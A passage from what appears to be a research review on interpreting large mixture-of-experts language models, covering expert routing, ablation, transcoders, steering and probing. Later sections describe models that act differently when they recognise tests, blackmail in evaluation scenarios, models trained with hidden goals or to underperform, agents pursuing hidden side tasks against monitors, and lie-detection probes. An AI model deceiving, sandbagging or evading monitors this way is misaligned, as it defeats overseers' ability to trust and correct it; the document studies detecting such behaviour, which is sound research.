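Experts 1 and 3 score highest. Their values of $s_i$ are 0.881 and 0.832, which gives weights of 0.514 and 0.486. If the shared expert writes (0.5, 0.5), the output is

$$(0.5, 0.5) + 0.514\,(1, 0) + 0.486\,(0, 2) \approx (1.01, 1.47).$$

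Experts 2 and 4 compute nothing for this token.

### Neurons that run for only a few tokens

In Llama 3.1 405B, every neuron has a value for every token. A DeepSeek-V3 MoE layer has 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 neurons in its routed experts, of which only 16,384 run for a given token. The others have no value, and if software stores zeros for them, a neuron whose expert didn't run looks the same as one that ran but was inactive.

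Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 6 whenever its expert runs, on French and Italian text alike, but the router sends the expert 40% of French tokens and 10% of Italian ones. If the tokens the expert didn't process are counted as zeros, the neuron averages 2.4 on French and 0.6 on Italian. It then looks like a French neuron, even though the difference comes entirely from the router. To avoid this, researchers should save the router's choice of experts with every activation, average only over the tokens the expert processed, and report separately how often the expert ran.

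Experiments also need more text, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. With even routing, collecting 5,000 activations from one expert takes 160,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and 240,000 in Kimi K2. Swapping a neuron's value between two prompts may be impossible, because the router may send "Louvre" and "Colosseum" to different experts. The residual stream and the layer's summed output exist for every token, so they are safer to swap.

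### Small edits that switch experts

Adding 0.1 to the second number of the toy vector, as a weak steering direction might, raises expert 2's raw score from 1.5 to 1.65, above expert 3's 1.6. Expert 2 then runs instead of expert 3, and the output changes from (1.01, 1.47) to (1.01, −0.48), so an edit of 0.1 changes the output's second number by almost 2.

Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a swap from gradients, would miss this. The scores of experts 1 and 3 don't depend on the second number, and expert 2 isn't running, so the gradient is zero and the estimated effect is zero too.

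The researcher can record the chosen experts in the original and edited runs and count the tokens for which they differ. The researcher can then repeat the edited run with the routing frozen, forcing every layer to use the experts and routing weights from the original run. In the toy example, the frozen run gives (1.01, 1.47) again, so the whole effect came from the switch in experts. Circuit tracing also treats attention patterns and rescaling steps as fixed. However, a frozen run can send vectors to an expert that the router would have sent elsewhere. A paper should report both runs, because the normal run measures what the edit does to the model and the frozen run helps explain why.

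The margin, the gap in $s_i + b_i$ between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, is also worth saving, because when it is tiny, rounding alone can change which experts are chosen. A comparison of 8-bit and 4-bit weights should therefore count switched experts as well as measure the distance between activations. Generating an answer and then reading it back to collect activations also needs some care, because the two passes may send a few tokens to different experts. The routing record and the activations should come from the same pass. If the choices are recomputed from saved activations, some will be wrong unless the biases are included.

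### Removing an expert

Researchers often test what a component does by removing it. In a dense model, this usually means setting its output to zero. In an MoE layer, they can remove it in two ways, each of which tests something different.

One way to remove an expert is to block it before the router chooses. If expert 3 is blocked in the toy layer, expert 2 takes its place, and the second number of the output falls from 1.47 to −0.46. About half of that drop comes from losing expert 3 and half from gaining expert 2. The other way is to let the router choose as usual and then set expert 3's output to zero. The second number then falls only to 0.5, which isolates what expert 3 contributed to the token. Blocking the expert is the right test for finding out how the model would behave without it, for example before pruning it to save memory.

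Either kind of removal changes the residual stream, so later layers may also route tokens to different experts. Freezing the routing in those layers separates the direct effect from the knock-on effects. A small effect doesn't show that the expert was unimportant, since the shared expert and the other seven still run and may perform some of the same computation.

### Transcoders for a layer with jumps

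Switches between experts are also a problem for transcoders. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) describes an MoE layer as dividing the input space into regions, each with its own set of running experts. The output can jump at every border, as it did in the toy example. Each MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 runs eight of its 256 experts on each token, which allows about 400 trillion possible sets, though real text surely uses only a small share of them. A transcoder with an ordinary activation function has no jumps, so it has to smooth over the model's. A top-k transcoder has jumps, but nothing makes them occur where the model's do.

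The contrast with dense models may be weaker than it looks. Boix-Adsera trained small networks to imitate the middle MLP of each of three dense models, the largest with about 410 million parameters. Imitators with an MoE design matched those with an ordinary MLP design while using fewer active parameters. This advantage largely vanished when he replaced the real activations with random vectors of the same mean and covariance. Dense layers may also treat different kinds of input quite differently, but without sharp boundaries between them.

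The natural way to handle the jumps is to let the transcoder use the routing. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each of the 128 routed experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary of 512 features. For each token, they used only the dictionaries of the eight chosen experts, with up to four features from each. They trained one version to rebuild each expert's output and another, a transcoder, to predict that output from the layer's input.

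They compared this with three designs that also allow 32 features per token. Two of them assign each dictionary to a position in the router's ranking, such as third-highest, regardless of which expert holds that position. One of these matches the main design in total number of features, and the other matches it in the number available to each token. The third design has 128 dictionaries but reassigns them to experts at random for every text.

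| Share of variance explained | Rebuilding the output | Predicting the output |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Per rank, same total features | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Per rank, same choice per token | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Per expert, shuffled | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Knowing which expert ran clearly helps, and it helps the transcoder more. Part of the advantage is geometric, because each expert in this model has 704 neurons and writes into a space of 2,816 dimensions. Its outputs can span at most a quarter of those dimensions, and a dictionary for that expert only has to cover that subspace. The shuffled transcoder does so badly partly because it cannot determine which expert's output to predict.

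The best designs still leave about half the variance unexplained after a short training run of 10 million tokens. Bistras and Johnson didn't test whether people can understand the features or whether the model still works with the reconstructions in place. Training took 10% to 16% longer than with the larger per-rank design, even though the method scores only a sixteenth as many features.

The idea would shrink the transcoder sets for the largest models. With 512 features per expert, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 1.9 billion transcoder parameters per layer, or 109 billion for all its MoE layers. Kimi K2 would need 169 billion, compared with the 400 billion estimated earlier for a set with 64 features per number in the activation. Both models would also need a separate transcoder for the shared expert, which Bistras and Johnson left out. It runs for every token and behaves like an ordinary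 MLP.

### What a single expert does

If each expert had one clear function, researchers could label the experts instead of training a dictionary. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 × 256 = 14,848 routed experts, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands or millions of features in a typical set of dictionaries.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee make the strongest case for this approach in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They first compared neurons in six MoE models and six dense ones, using 58 concepts such as verbs, LaTeX fractions and import statements in code. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept, and trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons. In the MoE models, they kept only the tokens that the router sent to the expert being probed. They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

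Probes that read a single neuron often came close to the best possible score in MoE models. They did much worse in dense models, but the gap closed as the probes read more neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open MoE model with about 1 billion active parameters, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Models that run a smaller share of their experts also had cleaner neurons. Mixtral 8x7B, which runs two of its eight experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128. Mixtral was the only model that Herbst and colleagues ran in 8-bit precision, so quantization may account for some of that difference.

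The comparison probably favours the MoE models somewhat. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best of 6,144 experts across all layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the best of 36 layers in the dense Qwen3-4B. Searching far more candidates makes a high score by chance more likely. The router has also done some of the sorting before the probe is applied, as they acknowledge.

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts by giving a language model 20 passages on which each expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream and asking for a one-sentence description. Another model used the description to separate 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where it wasn't. Most experts in the layers they tested scored above 0.8. The descriptions are often very specific. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of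 Iran. They conclude that experts do narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects such as biology.

They also checked 30 OLMoE experts with new prompts written from the labels. The expert was usually either the largest contributor to the expected word or among the eight largest. Being among the eight largest is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and helps at all is in that group. On prompts written for other experts, the expert didn't run in 80% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels predict routing, but the test measured the experts' contributions without removing the experts.

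Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They used SAEs on OLMoE and on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predict when the router chooses it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one subject would have all 20 features in one group, and 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The average was 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, closer to random than to one subject. One expert responds both to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

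They suggest two reasons why training would produce such mixtures. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, which makes it less likely to send a whole document about medicine to the same few experts. Their method may overstate the mixing a little, because it assigns each feature to at most one expert, so some of an expert's related features may be assigned to other experts.

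Lasy and colleagues also tested the labelling method from *The Expert Strikes Back*. It scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where 19% of the experts scored zero because their descriptions were too narrow. Descriptions built from SAE features scored 0.49 and 0.60 on the same models. Differences between the tests explain most of the gap between 0.305 and Herbst and colleagues' 0.8. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so a model that always answers "active" scores 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, which lowers that score to 0.26. Lasy and colleagues' scorer was also stricter, and their positive passages included any token that the router sent to the expert, not just those where the expert wrote most strongly.

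The labels from *The Expert Strikes Back* describe what an expert does when it is most active, and these results give little information about what it does otherwise. Removing the LaTeX expert from a model would probably damage more than its handling of LaTeX. Even the better descriptions, which score 0.49, leave much of the routing in gpt-oss-20b unexplained.

### Neurons and shared directions

Another approach is to start from the layer's output and ask which experts produced it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with about a million features on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The layer's output is a weighted sum, so the strength of an active feature with encoder direction $e$ and constant term $b$ splits exactly into one part per expert:

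$$f = b + \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} p_i\, (e \cdot E_i(x)).$$

In the toy layer, a feature that reads the second number gets 0.97 from expert 3 and nothing from expert 1. In DeepSeek-V3, the shared expert would add one more term.

Zhuo and colleagues found that a feature's strength usually comes from very few experts. At layer 30, the largest contributor accounts for 51% of the positive contributions on average, while the largest router weight averages only 23%. They call an expert dominant for a feature if it supplies at least a fifth of the feature's strength on average across a large body of text. At layer 30, 62% of features have exactly one dominant expert and 23% have two. One expert's features are mostly about Java and Android, another's about web pages, and a third's about geography and weather.

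The percentages imply that each expert dominates about 9,000 features on average. That many features could cover many subjects, so although the result looks like support for labelling experts, it is also compatible with the mixtures in *RouterInterp*. The size of the SAE may also matter. With a million features, it might learn several versions of one concept, one for each expert that writes it, and each version would then appear to belong to a single expert. Training a smaller SAE on the same layer would test this.

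Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, argue for the neuron as the unit of analysis. They scored every neuron in six MoE models by how much it adds to the layer's output, including the router's weight, on text from areas such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of text from the same area shared 58% to 74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples from different areas shared 15% to 24%. About 6% would be expected by chance. Multiple-choice questions and free-form answers in the same area shared only about 35%, so the format of the text also matters.

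The important neurons are spread unevenly across the experts. For a given area, between 13% and 23% of experts hold an unusually large share of its neurons, and together they contain 66% to 83% of the neurons that matter only for that area. The router also tends to send them more text from that area, with median correlations between 0.37 and 0.67 across the models. But these experts also hold neurons for other areas. This helps explain why studies that count how often an expert runs have reached conflicting conclusions for years about whether experts specialise.

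Zhou and colleagues also compared neuron scores between successive checkpoints of three model families with public training histories. The ranking of neurons kept changing during pretraining, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but hardly changed during post-training, when the correlations were above 0.99. This is encouraging for comparing DeepSeek-V3's base model with V3 and R1 neuron by neuron. But the models in those three families are small, and R1's long reinforcement learning may have changed the ranking more.

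Even when the neurons inside each expert are easy to interpret, the layer's output may not be. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained small dense and MoE models from scratch and had a language model describe each of the 768 numbers that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. The descriptions were less specific for the standard MoE model (scoring 0.268) than for the dense one (0.375). All the experts write to the same 768 numbers, so a concept that is easy to read inside one expert gets mixed with others in the sum. Their MoE models had 768 experts with eight neurons each, quite unlike DeepSeek-V3's, so the result is only suggestive.

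On the evidence so far, the best unit for most questions is a direction in the layer's summed output, such as an SAE feature. It exists for every token, later layers use it, and the formula above shows which experts produced it. Neurons are a good choice when no dictionary is available, as long as the researcher compares only tokens that reached the same expert. Whole experts are easy to remove or count, but an expert's label is a poor summary of what it does. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about published work in which removing a small set of experts stops a model from refusing. Those experts take part in refusing, but that may be a small fraction of what they do.

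### What the router's rows contain

The router may itself be a source of directions. When the model trains on a token, the gradient pushes the router row of each chosen expert along the token's vector $x$, or directly away from it, and pushes the input weights of that expert's neurons along the same line. Experts that don't run get no such push from the prediction loss. Ahrac and colleagues argue that a router row and its expert are therefore shaped by the same tokens, and predict that an expert will respond more strongly to tokens for which its router score is high.

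They tested this on the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles, in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Among the experts that ran, higher scores went with stronger responses in all three models. The differences between chosen and unchosen experts were less consistent. An expert's neurons combine two readings of the input, called the gate and the up projection. In OLMoE, both were stronger for chosen experts in every layer. In Qwen3, only the gate was reliably stronger. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only the up projection was, and the gate was stronger in just 22 of 40 layers.

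Ahrac and colleagues also intervened in OLMoE with the routing frozen. One layer at a time, they removed the part of each chosen expert's input that lies along its router row, and compared the damage with that from removing 32 other directions taken from the expert's own weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router direction did 1.6 to 54 times as much damage as removing the typical control, but in all but one layer at least one control direction did more. A router row is therefore a useful direction to examine, and takes no extra computation to obtain, but it isn't the main part of the input that the expert uses.

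How developers balance the load also affects the router rows. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in this. One used biases like DeepSeek's, and the other used the older method, an extra training loss that penalises uneven routing. The extra loss made the rows much more alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 for the biases. OLMoE and Mixtral use the older method, so their routers may be a poor guide to DeepSeek-V3's.

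### Results above 200 billion parameters

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models a tenth the size of DeepSeek-V3 or smaller.

| Study | Largest model | Total parameters | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | Whole expert |
| Lasy and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 21B | SAE features that predict routing |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | SAE features split by expert |
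| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B | Neuron |
| Bistras and Johnson | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B | Features within an expert |
| Ahrac and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 280B | Router row |

Of the six studies, only Ahrac and colleagues' used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, V4-Flash. They only observed that model and ran their intervention on OLMoE, which is about a fortieth the size. Their results were also weaker on V4-Flash than on OLMoE, which is a reason not to assume that the other findings grow stronger with scale. In separate work, Olson and colleagues reported in 2025 that routing in open MoE models with more than 100 billion parameters depends on what a word means in its sentence. An early version of that work examined the full DeepSeek-R1. Their findings are about which experts run and don't establish what those experts compute.

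Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 because they lacked the memory, but they expect their findings to hold there because its routing is about as sparse. Their trend also supports this, since DeepSeek-V3 runs 3% of its routed experts per token and Kimi K2 runs 2%, compared with 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. But the trend rests on six models, which also differ in training data and load balancing.

The neuron scores from Zhou and colleagues would be the easiest result to repeat on DeepSeek-V3 or R1. They require only forward passes over about 1,150 documents and software that can read the neurons inside each expert, with no dictionary or gradients. Failing to find the same overlap within subject areas would be informative, because it appeared in all six of the smaller models.

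## Steering and probing the largest open models

Every token has a residual stream, whichever experts the router picks, so directions in it are convenient to work with in a very large MoE model. Researchers have now probed and steered models with at least a trillion parameters, although the evidence is much better for probing than for steering.

### Making a direction and testing it

The simplest recipe needs two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) describes the difference-in-means method, which subtracts the average activation on one set from the average on the other:

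$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-}.$$

The researcher picks a strength $\alpha$ and replaces each activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ with $h + \alpha v_\ell$. At $\alpha = 1$ this moves the average of the second set onto the average of the first. At $\alpha = 5$ later layers receive vectors that probably no ordinary prompt would produce, so strange output is unsurprising.

The same direction can serve as a probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which covers six open models of up to 49 billion parameters, scores a prompt by projecting its activation onto the direction, scaled to unit length. Steering raises that score at the steered layer by exactly $\alpha \lVert v_\ell \rVert$, whatever the direction represents, so a higher score there doesn't show that steering worked. Evidence that it worked has to come from later layers or from the model's text.

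An SAE supplies directions without contrasting prompts. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, steer with the decoder direction $d_i$ of feature $i$:

$$h' = h + \lambda A_{\max} d_i,$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the feature's peak strength on a sample of text. Even $\lambda = 1$ is a strong push, because it adds the feature's peak to every token and most features are inactive on nearly all tokens.

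Researchers can't calculate the right layer and steering strength in advance, so they try several of each. They should choose the combination on one set of prompts and report its effect on another, since the best of fifty combinations will look good partly by luck. They also need enough runs. If a behaviour appears in 20% of 100 runs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100}$, or 4 percentage points, so a drop to 14% could easily be chance.

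A model that writes nonsense also stops lying and refusing, so a drop in the rate of either can mean that steering broke the model. Reading samples catches the worst cases. It also helps to run an ordinary benchmark at the same steering strength and to check the probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with directions of the same length that are unrelated to the concept. An experiment on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 shows how much this last control matters.

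### Awareness of being tested

According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic studied how readily Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised evaluations before releasing the model. It also used steering vectors to suppress that recognition. The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated the approach on GLM-5, using a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone.

Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that the team's control vectors changed the blackmail rate as much as the intended vectors did. The team built the controls from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book was placed. The article is labeled "AI-generated" and relies on a single source, so the team's own post is a better source for the exact rates.

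This means that the change in blackmail can't be attributed to the concept in the vector, because almost any vector of that size may have the same effect. GLM-5 may still recognise tests, and that recognition may still affect blackmail. One or two controls are therefore too few. With 19 unrelated directions as controls, the intended direction would have the largest effect of the 20 by chance one time in 20.

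Steering has worked better where researchers knew what the model had learned. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write Python type hints more often when a prompt looked like an evaluation. Steering with a vector taken from the model before this training made the trained model behave during evaluation as it would in deployment. But the team planted this harmless behavior, and a model that learned to behave well during tests without anyone intending it may not respond to steering in the same way.

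*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) used steering to change how strongly smaller reasoning models represented being in a test, and found that some then handled harmful requests more safely and others less safely. The DeepSeek model in that study was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on text generated by R1, so the finding is not direct evidence about the full R1.

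There is also no reliable trend to extrapolate from small models to large ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes separate test prompts from ordinary ones better as models grow, but it excludes the Qwen models from its main analysis because they didn't follow the pattern. It also plots the best probe from each model. Larger models usually have more layers to choose from, which would raise their best score a little even if nothing else changed.

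Asking the model or reading its output is a poor substitute for a probe here. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no verbalized evaluation awareness in most of the open models it surveyed on agentic misalignment scenarios. A model may also notice the steering itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned open models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it carried. The next section covers tests on models without this training.

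### Steering R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire used its R1 dictionaries mainly to steer the model, and met two problems that it had not seen in models without reasoning training. The first was that steering from the first token of a response, as Goodfire usually does, failed in R1. Steering took effect only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". The activation spikes mentioned earlier come near the end of this opening in R1, but at the very beginning of a response in other models.

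Goodfire suggests that R1 saw such openings so often in training that it processes them as part of the prompt. To test this, a researcher could force R1 to begin its reasoning with a different sentence. If the explanation is right, steering should then work sooner. If steering still fails for the first dozen or so tokens, the stock phrase is not the cause.

The second problem is over-steering. In most models, strengthening a feature too much makes the output fixate on the concept and then become incoherent. When Goodfire strengthened some R1 features, the output first changed as intended, then returned to the original behaviour, and only then became incoherent. For example, when R1 is asked "What is the meaning of life?", a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortens its thinking at some strengths but not at higher ones.

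| Goodfire's claim about R1 | What it published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Steering fails before the opening ends | A description and one example prompt | Anecdote |
| Activations spike near the end of the opening | A description without figures | Anecdote |
| English reasoning traces start with "Okay," | More than 95% of them | Measured |
| Over-steering first restores normal behaviour | A description and one example prompt | Anecdote |

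The only measured result concerns R1's text, not steering, and Goodfire acknowledges that it had not investigated the effects systematically. Its working hypothesis is that an over-steered R1 detects that its activations are confused and corrects course, which training on long problems might encourage. If so, attempts to suppress dishonest answers in reasoning models could fail for the same reason.

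Another, more mundane possibility is that stronger steering at layer 37 sends later tokens to different experts in R1's MoE layers, which could cancel the effect. Running the over-steered model with its routing frozen would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, sweeping the strength in small steps is safer than testing one high value, which could miss the range where a feature works and lead a researcher to conclude that it does nothing.

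There is less evidence for Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire reports steering the model's chain of thought by turning features from its SAE up or down while the model was still reasoning. Its post includes a picture and points readers to a live demonstration, but gives no success rate, comparison with control directions or check on the quality of the resulting code, and doesn't explain how the steering works. The evidence shows that the software can change a trillion-parameter model while it runs, but not how dependable the features are.

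Goodfire presents steering the reasoning as an advance on prompting, which it says generally changes a model's output but not its reasoning trace. This claim seems too strong, because a hint in a prompt often appears in the reasoning, and one of the lie-detection tests below had to account for that.

### Reasoning features and the model they came from

The best-known claim about reasoning features in "DeepSeek-R1" comes from Galichin and colleagues, who studied a much smaller model. They trained their SAE on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model distilled from R1. The SAE was trained on about 800 million tokens, half from ordinary chat and half from reasoning traces written by the full R1. They did not test the features on the full R1.

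They first compared R1's solutions to mathematics problems with the reference solutions, and picked ten words that R1 used far more often and that are uncommon in books. They scored each SAE feature by how much more it activated on those words than on other tokens, with a penalty for features that responded to only a few of the ten. They chose 30 of the 100 highest-scoring features by hand. For the benchmark runs, they steered one feature at a time at $\lambda = 2$, which adds twice the feature's peak strength.

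| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.6% | 91.0% | 54.0% | 12,000 |
| 15136 | 60.0% | 89.6% | 50.5% | 13,800 |
| 17456 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 53.0% | 14,200 |
| 46379 | 53.3% | 92.4% | 55.5% | 15,500 |
| 62777 | 56.6% | 93.0% | 48.5% | 12,900 |

AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions. All four features made the model write more, but only feature 46379 improved every score. With that feature, the model correctly answered two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, about seven more of the 500 in MATH-500, and about three more of the 198 in GPQA Diamond. These differences are small enough to be chance, and the baseline was an unsteered model, not one steered with an unrelated feature.

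Longer output is the better-supported result, but it also has a less interesting explanation. A feature that makes words like "wait" and "alternatively" more likely would lead the model to write more checking steps even if the feature played no part in the reasoning itself. The selection method is biased towards such features because it starts from a list of words.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They inserted tokens associated with a candidate feature into unrelated text to see whether those tokens alone activated it. For candidates that depended on context, they used a language model to write passages that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. They conclude that in the settings they studied, SAEs tend to pick out simple cues that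 accompany reasoning. They argue mathematically that a sparsity penalty favours a stable cue, which takes one direction to describe, over reasoning itself, which varies along many directions.

Goodfire's R1 dictionary has features with similar labels, including at least one for backtracking, and the same objection applies to them until someone runs the same tests. Those tests wouldn't take much compute. The inserted-token test needs only layer-37 activations for a few thousand short texts, which a researcher can collect from a shared copy of R1.

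### Detecting false statements

The strongest results on very large models come from probing, and most are about detecting lies. Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Random guessing gives 50%. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest statements) depends on the score above which the researcher counts a statement as a lie.

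Early work used small models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters but exceeded 90% accuracy on R1-distilled versions of the larger models. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encode deception in a single model, so removing or steering one may leave many others intact.

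In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. One detector is a language model that reads the chain of thought, one uses log-probabilities, and two are probes. For each trivia question that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, they collected one answer when it was instructed to be honest and one when it was instructed or pressured to lie. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, which is encouraging for probing the largest models.

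They then fine-tuned Qwen models of 27 billion parameters to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked in the chain of thought that the model did hold the belief. On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the probes and the log-probability detector fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The chain-of-thought reader reached 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the team kept only models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues also reran an influential 2025 probe study and found a mistake in the code that set the probe's threshold. The probe's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

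Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, are more optimistic and worked with larger models, namely Qwen3.5-397B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. They gathered 163,016 transcripts, half containing a statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript, and trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. To score a step, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", use the probe to score two forced answers, and subtract one score from the other. This cancels much of the effect of the transcript's subject matter.

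The researchers tested the probes on agents working through computer tasks, some of which had been told to complete a hidden side task. Their best probes scored 98.7% and 98.0% AUROC on two sets of tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitor that reads the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a 1% false alarm rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more steps from the side task onwards than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. These comparisons are less decisive than they sound because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data itself, and monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5 did badly partly because their providers blocked many of the requests.

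The model's design may also matter. On the largest Qwen and Nemotron models, simple probes that read one token in one layer at a time scored close to probes that combine many tokens and layers. On Kimi K3, the simple probes scored 0.89, or 0.94 with a small neural network, while the combined probes reached 0.98. K3 keeps earlier reasoning in the transcript, but Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled that out as the cause of the gap. Another possible cause is K3's unusual residual stream, in which no single layer holds a plain sum of everything before it, but nobody seems to have tested that.

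The next tests used falsehoods that no reader could spot from the transcript, because they depend on what the model believes. In one test, models answered multiple-choice questions the same way ten times out of ten, then changed their answer after a hint. The best probes did nearly perfectly on Qwen3.5-9B and larger models. So did a much simpler method, which asks the model a follow-up question about its response and takes the difference between the log-probabilities of an admission and a denial.

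The result was similar for eight Qwen3.6-27B models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% AUROC on five of the models and 63% on one that underperforms at mathematics. The median was 90.8%, compared with 91.3% for the log-probability measure. These scores are higher than Cooney and colleagues' partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues measured AUROC rather than balanced accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged.

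In these belief tests, access to activations added little beyond log-probabilities, which some closed models' APIs also return. It added more in the agent tests, where the probes clearly beat the log-probability measure at low false-alarm rates. Neither group has tested a model trained to lie that is close to K3 in size.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to push enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. The probe scored 99.7% at detecting the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 75% when a free user asked the same question. The model may not have the goal when talking to free users, in which case its denial isn't a lie. If so, an auditor who tests a model in the wrong context could get a truthful answer that doesn't reveal the goal.

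### Political censorship

Chinese open models provide an unusual test for probes because they make false statements on political subjects without researchers training them to. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers to 90 sensitive questions from six models, including Qwen3.5-397B, and a Claude model rated how false each answer was. All four probes reached at least 98% AUROC on every model except the smallest. The probes were trained on a general collection of falsehoods, which makes it more plausible that they detect something about honesty and less plausible that they recognise political topics.

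The test is easier than ordinary use would be because the researchers kept only answers that the judge scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100, which excluded evasive and half-true ones. A high score on the test also shows only that the activations differ between the two groups. The model may know the truth and say otherwise, but the difference could also come from how confident or scripted the answers sound.

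For the full DeepSeek models, the published evidence on censorship comes from their outputs. *R1dacted* (2025) sent DeepSeek-V3 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor, and V3 censored 1,344 of them, or 13%. This rate was significantly lower than R1's, but selecting prompts that R1 censors would make almost any other model look less censored. A fair comparison needs prompts chosen without reference to either model. Because the weights of both models are available, researchers could then apply the same probe to each and see whether R1's extra censorship shows up in its activations. *Steering the CensorShip* found that a steering vector can measure and change how much a model censors, which suggests that such a comparison would work.

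### Reading activations without a dictionary

Three newer methods turn activations into words without an SAE. Each needs some training for every model, and the amount largely determines the size of the largest model it has been used on.

| Method | Output | Largest open model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | Words a layer is leaning towards | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 280B |
| Natural language autoencoder | A written description | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B |
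| Activation oracle | Answers to questions | Trillion-parameter models, going by a report's title | About 1T |

The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens, which ignores everything the later layers do. The Jacobian lens approximates those layers with a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on a layer near the end. The word scores are then

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

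where $W_U$ holds the token vectors $u_t$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* uses the question "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", which a Qwen model answers without writing out any steps. The lens is supposed to show "spider" at a layer in between.

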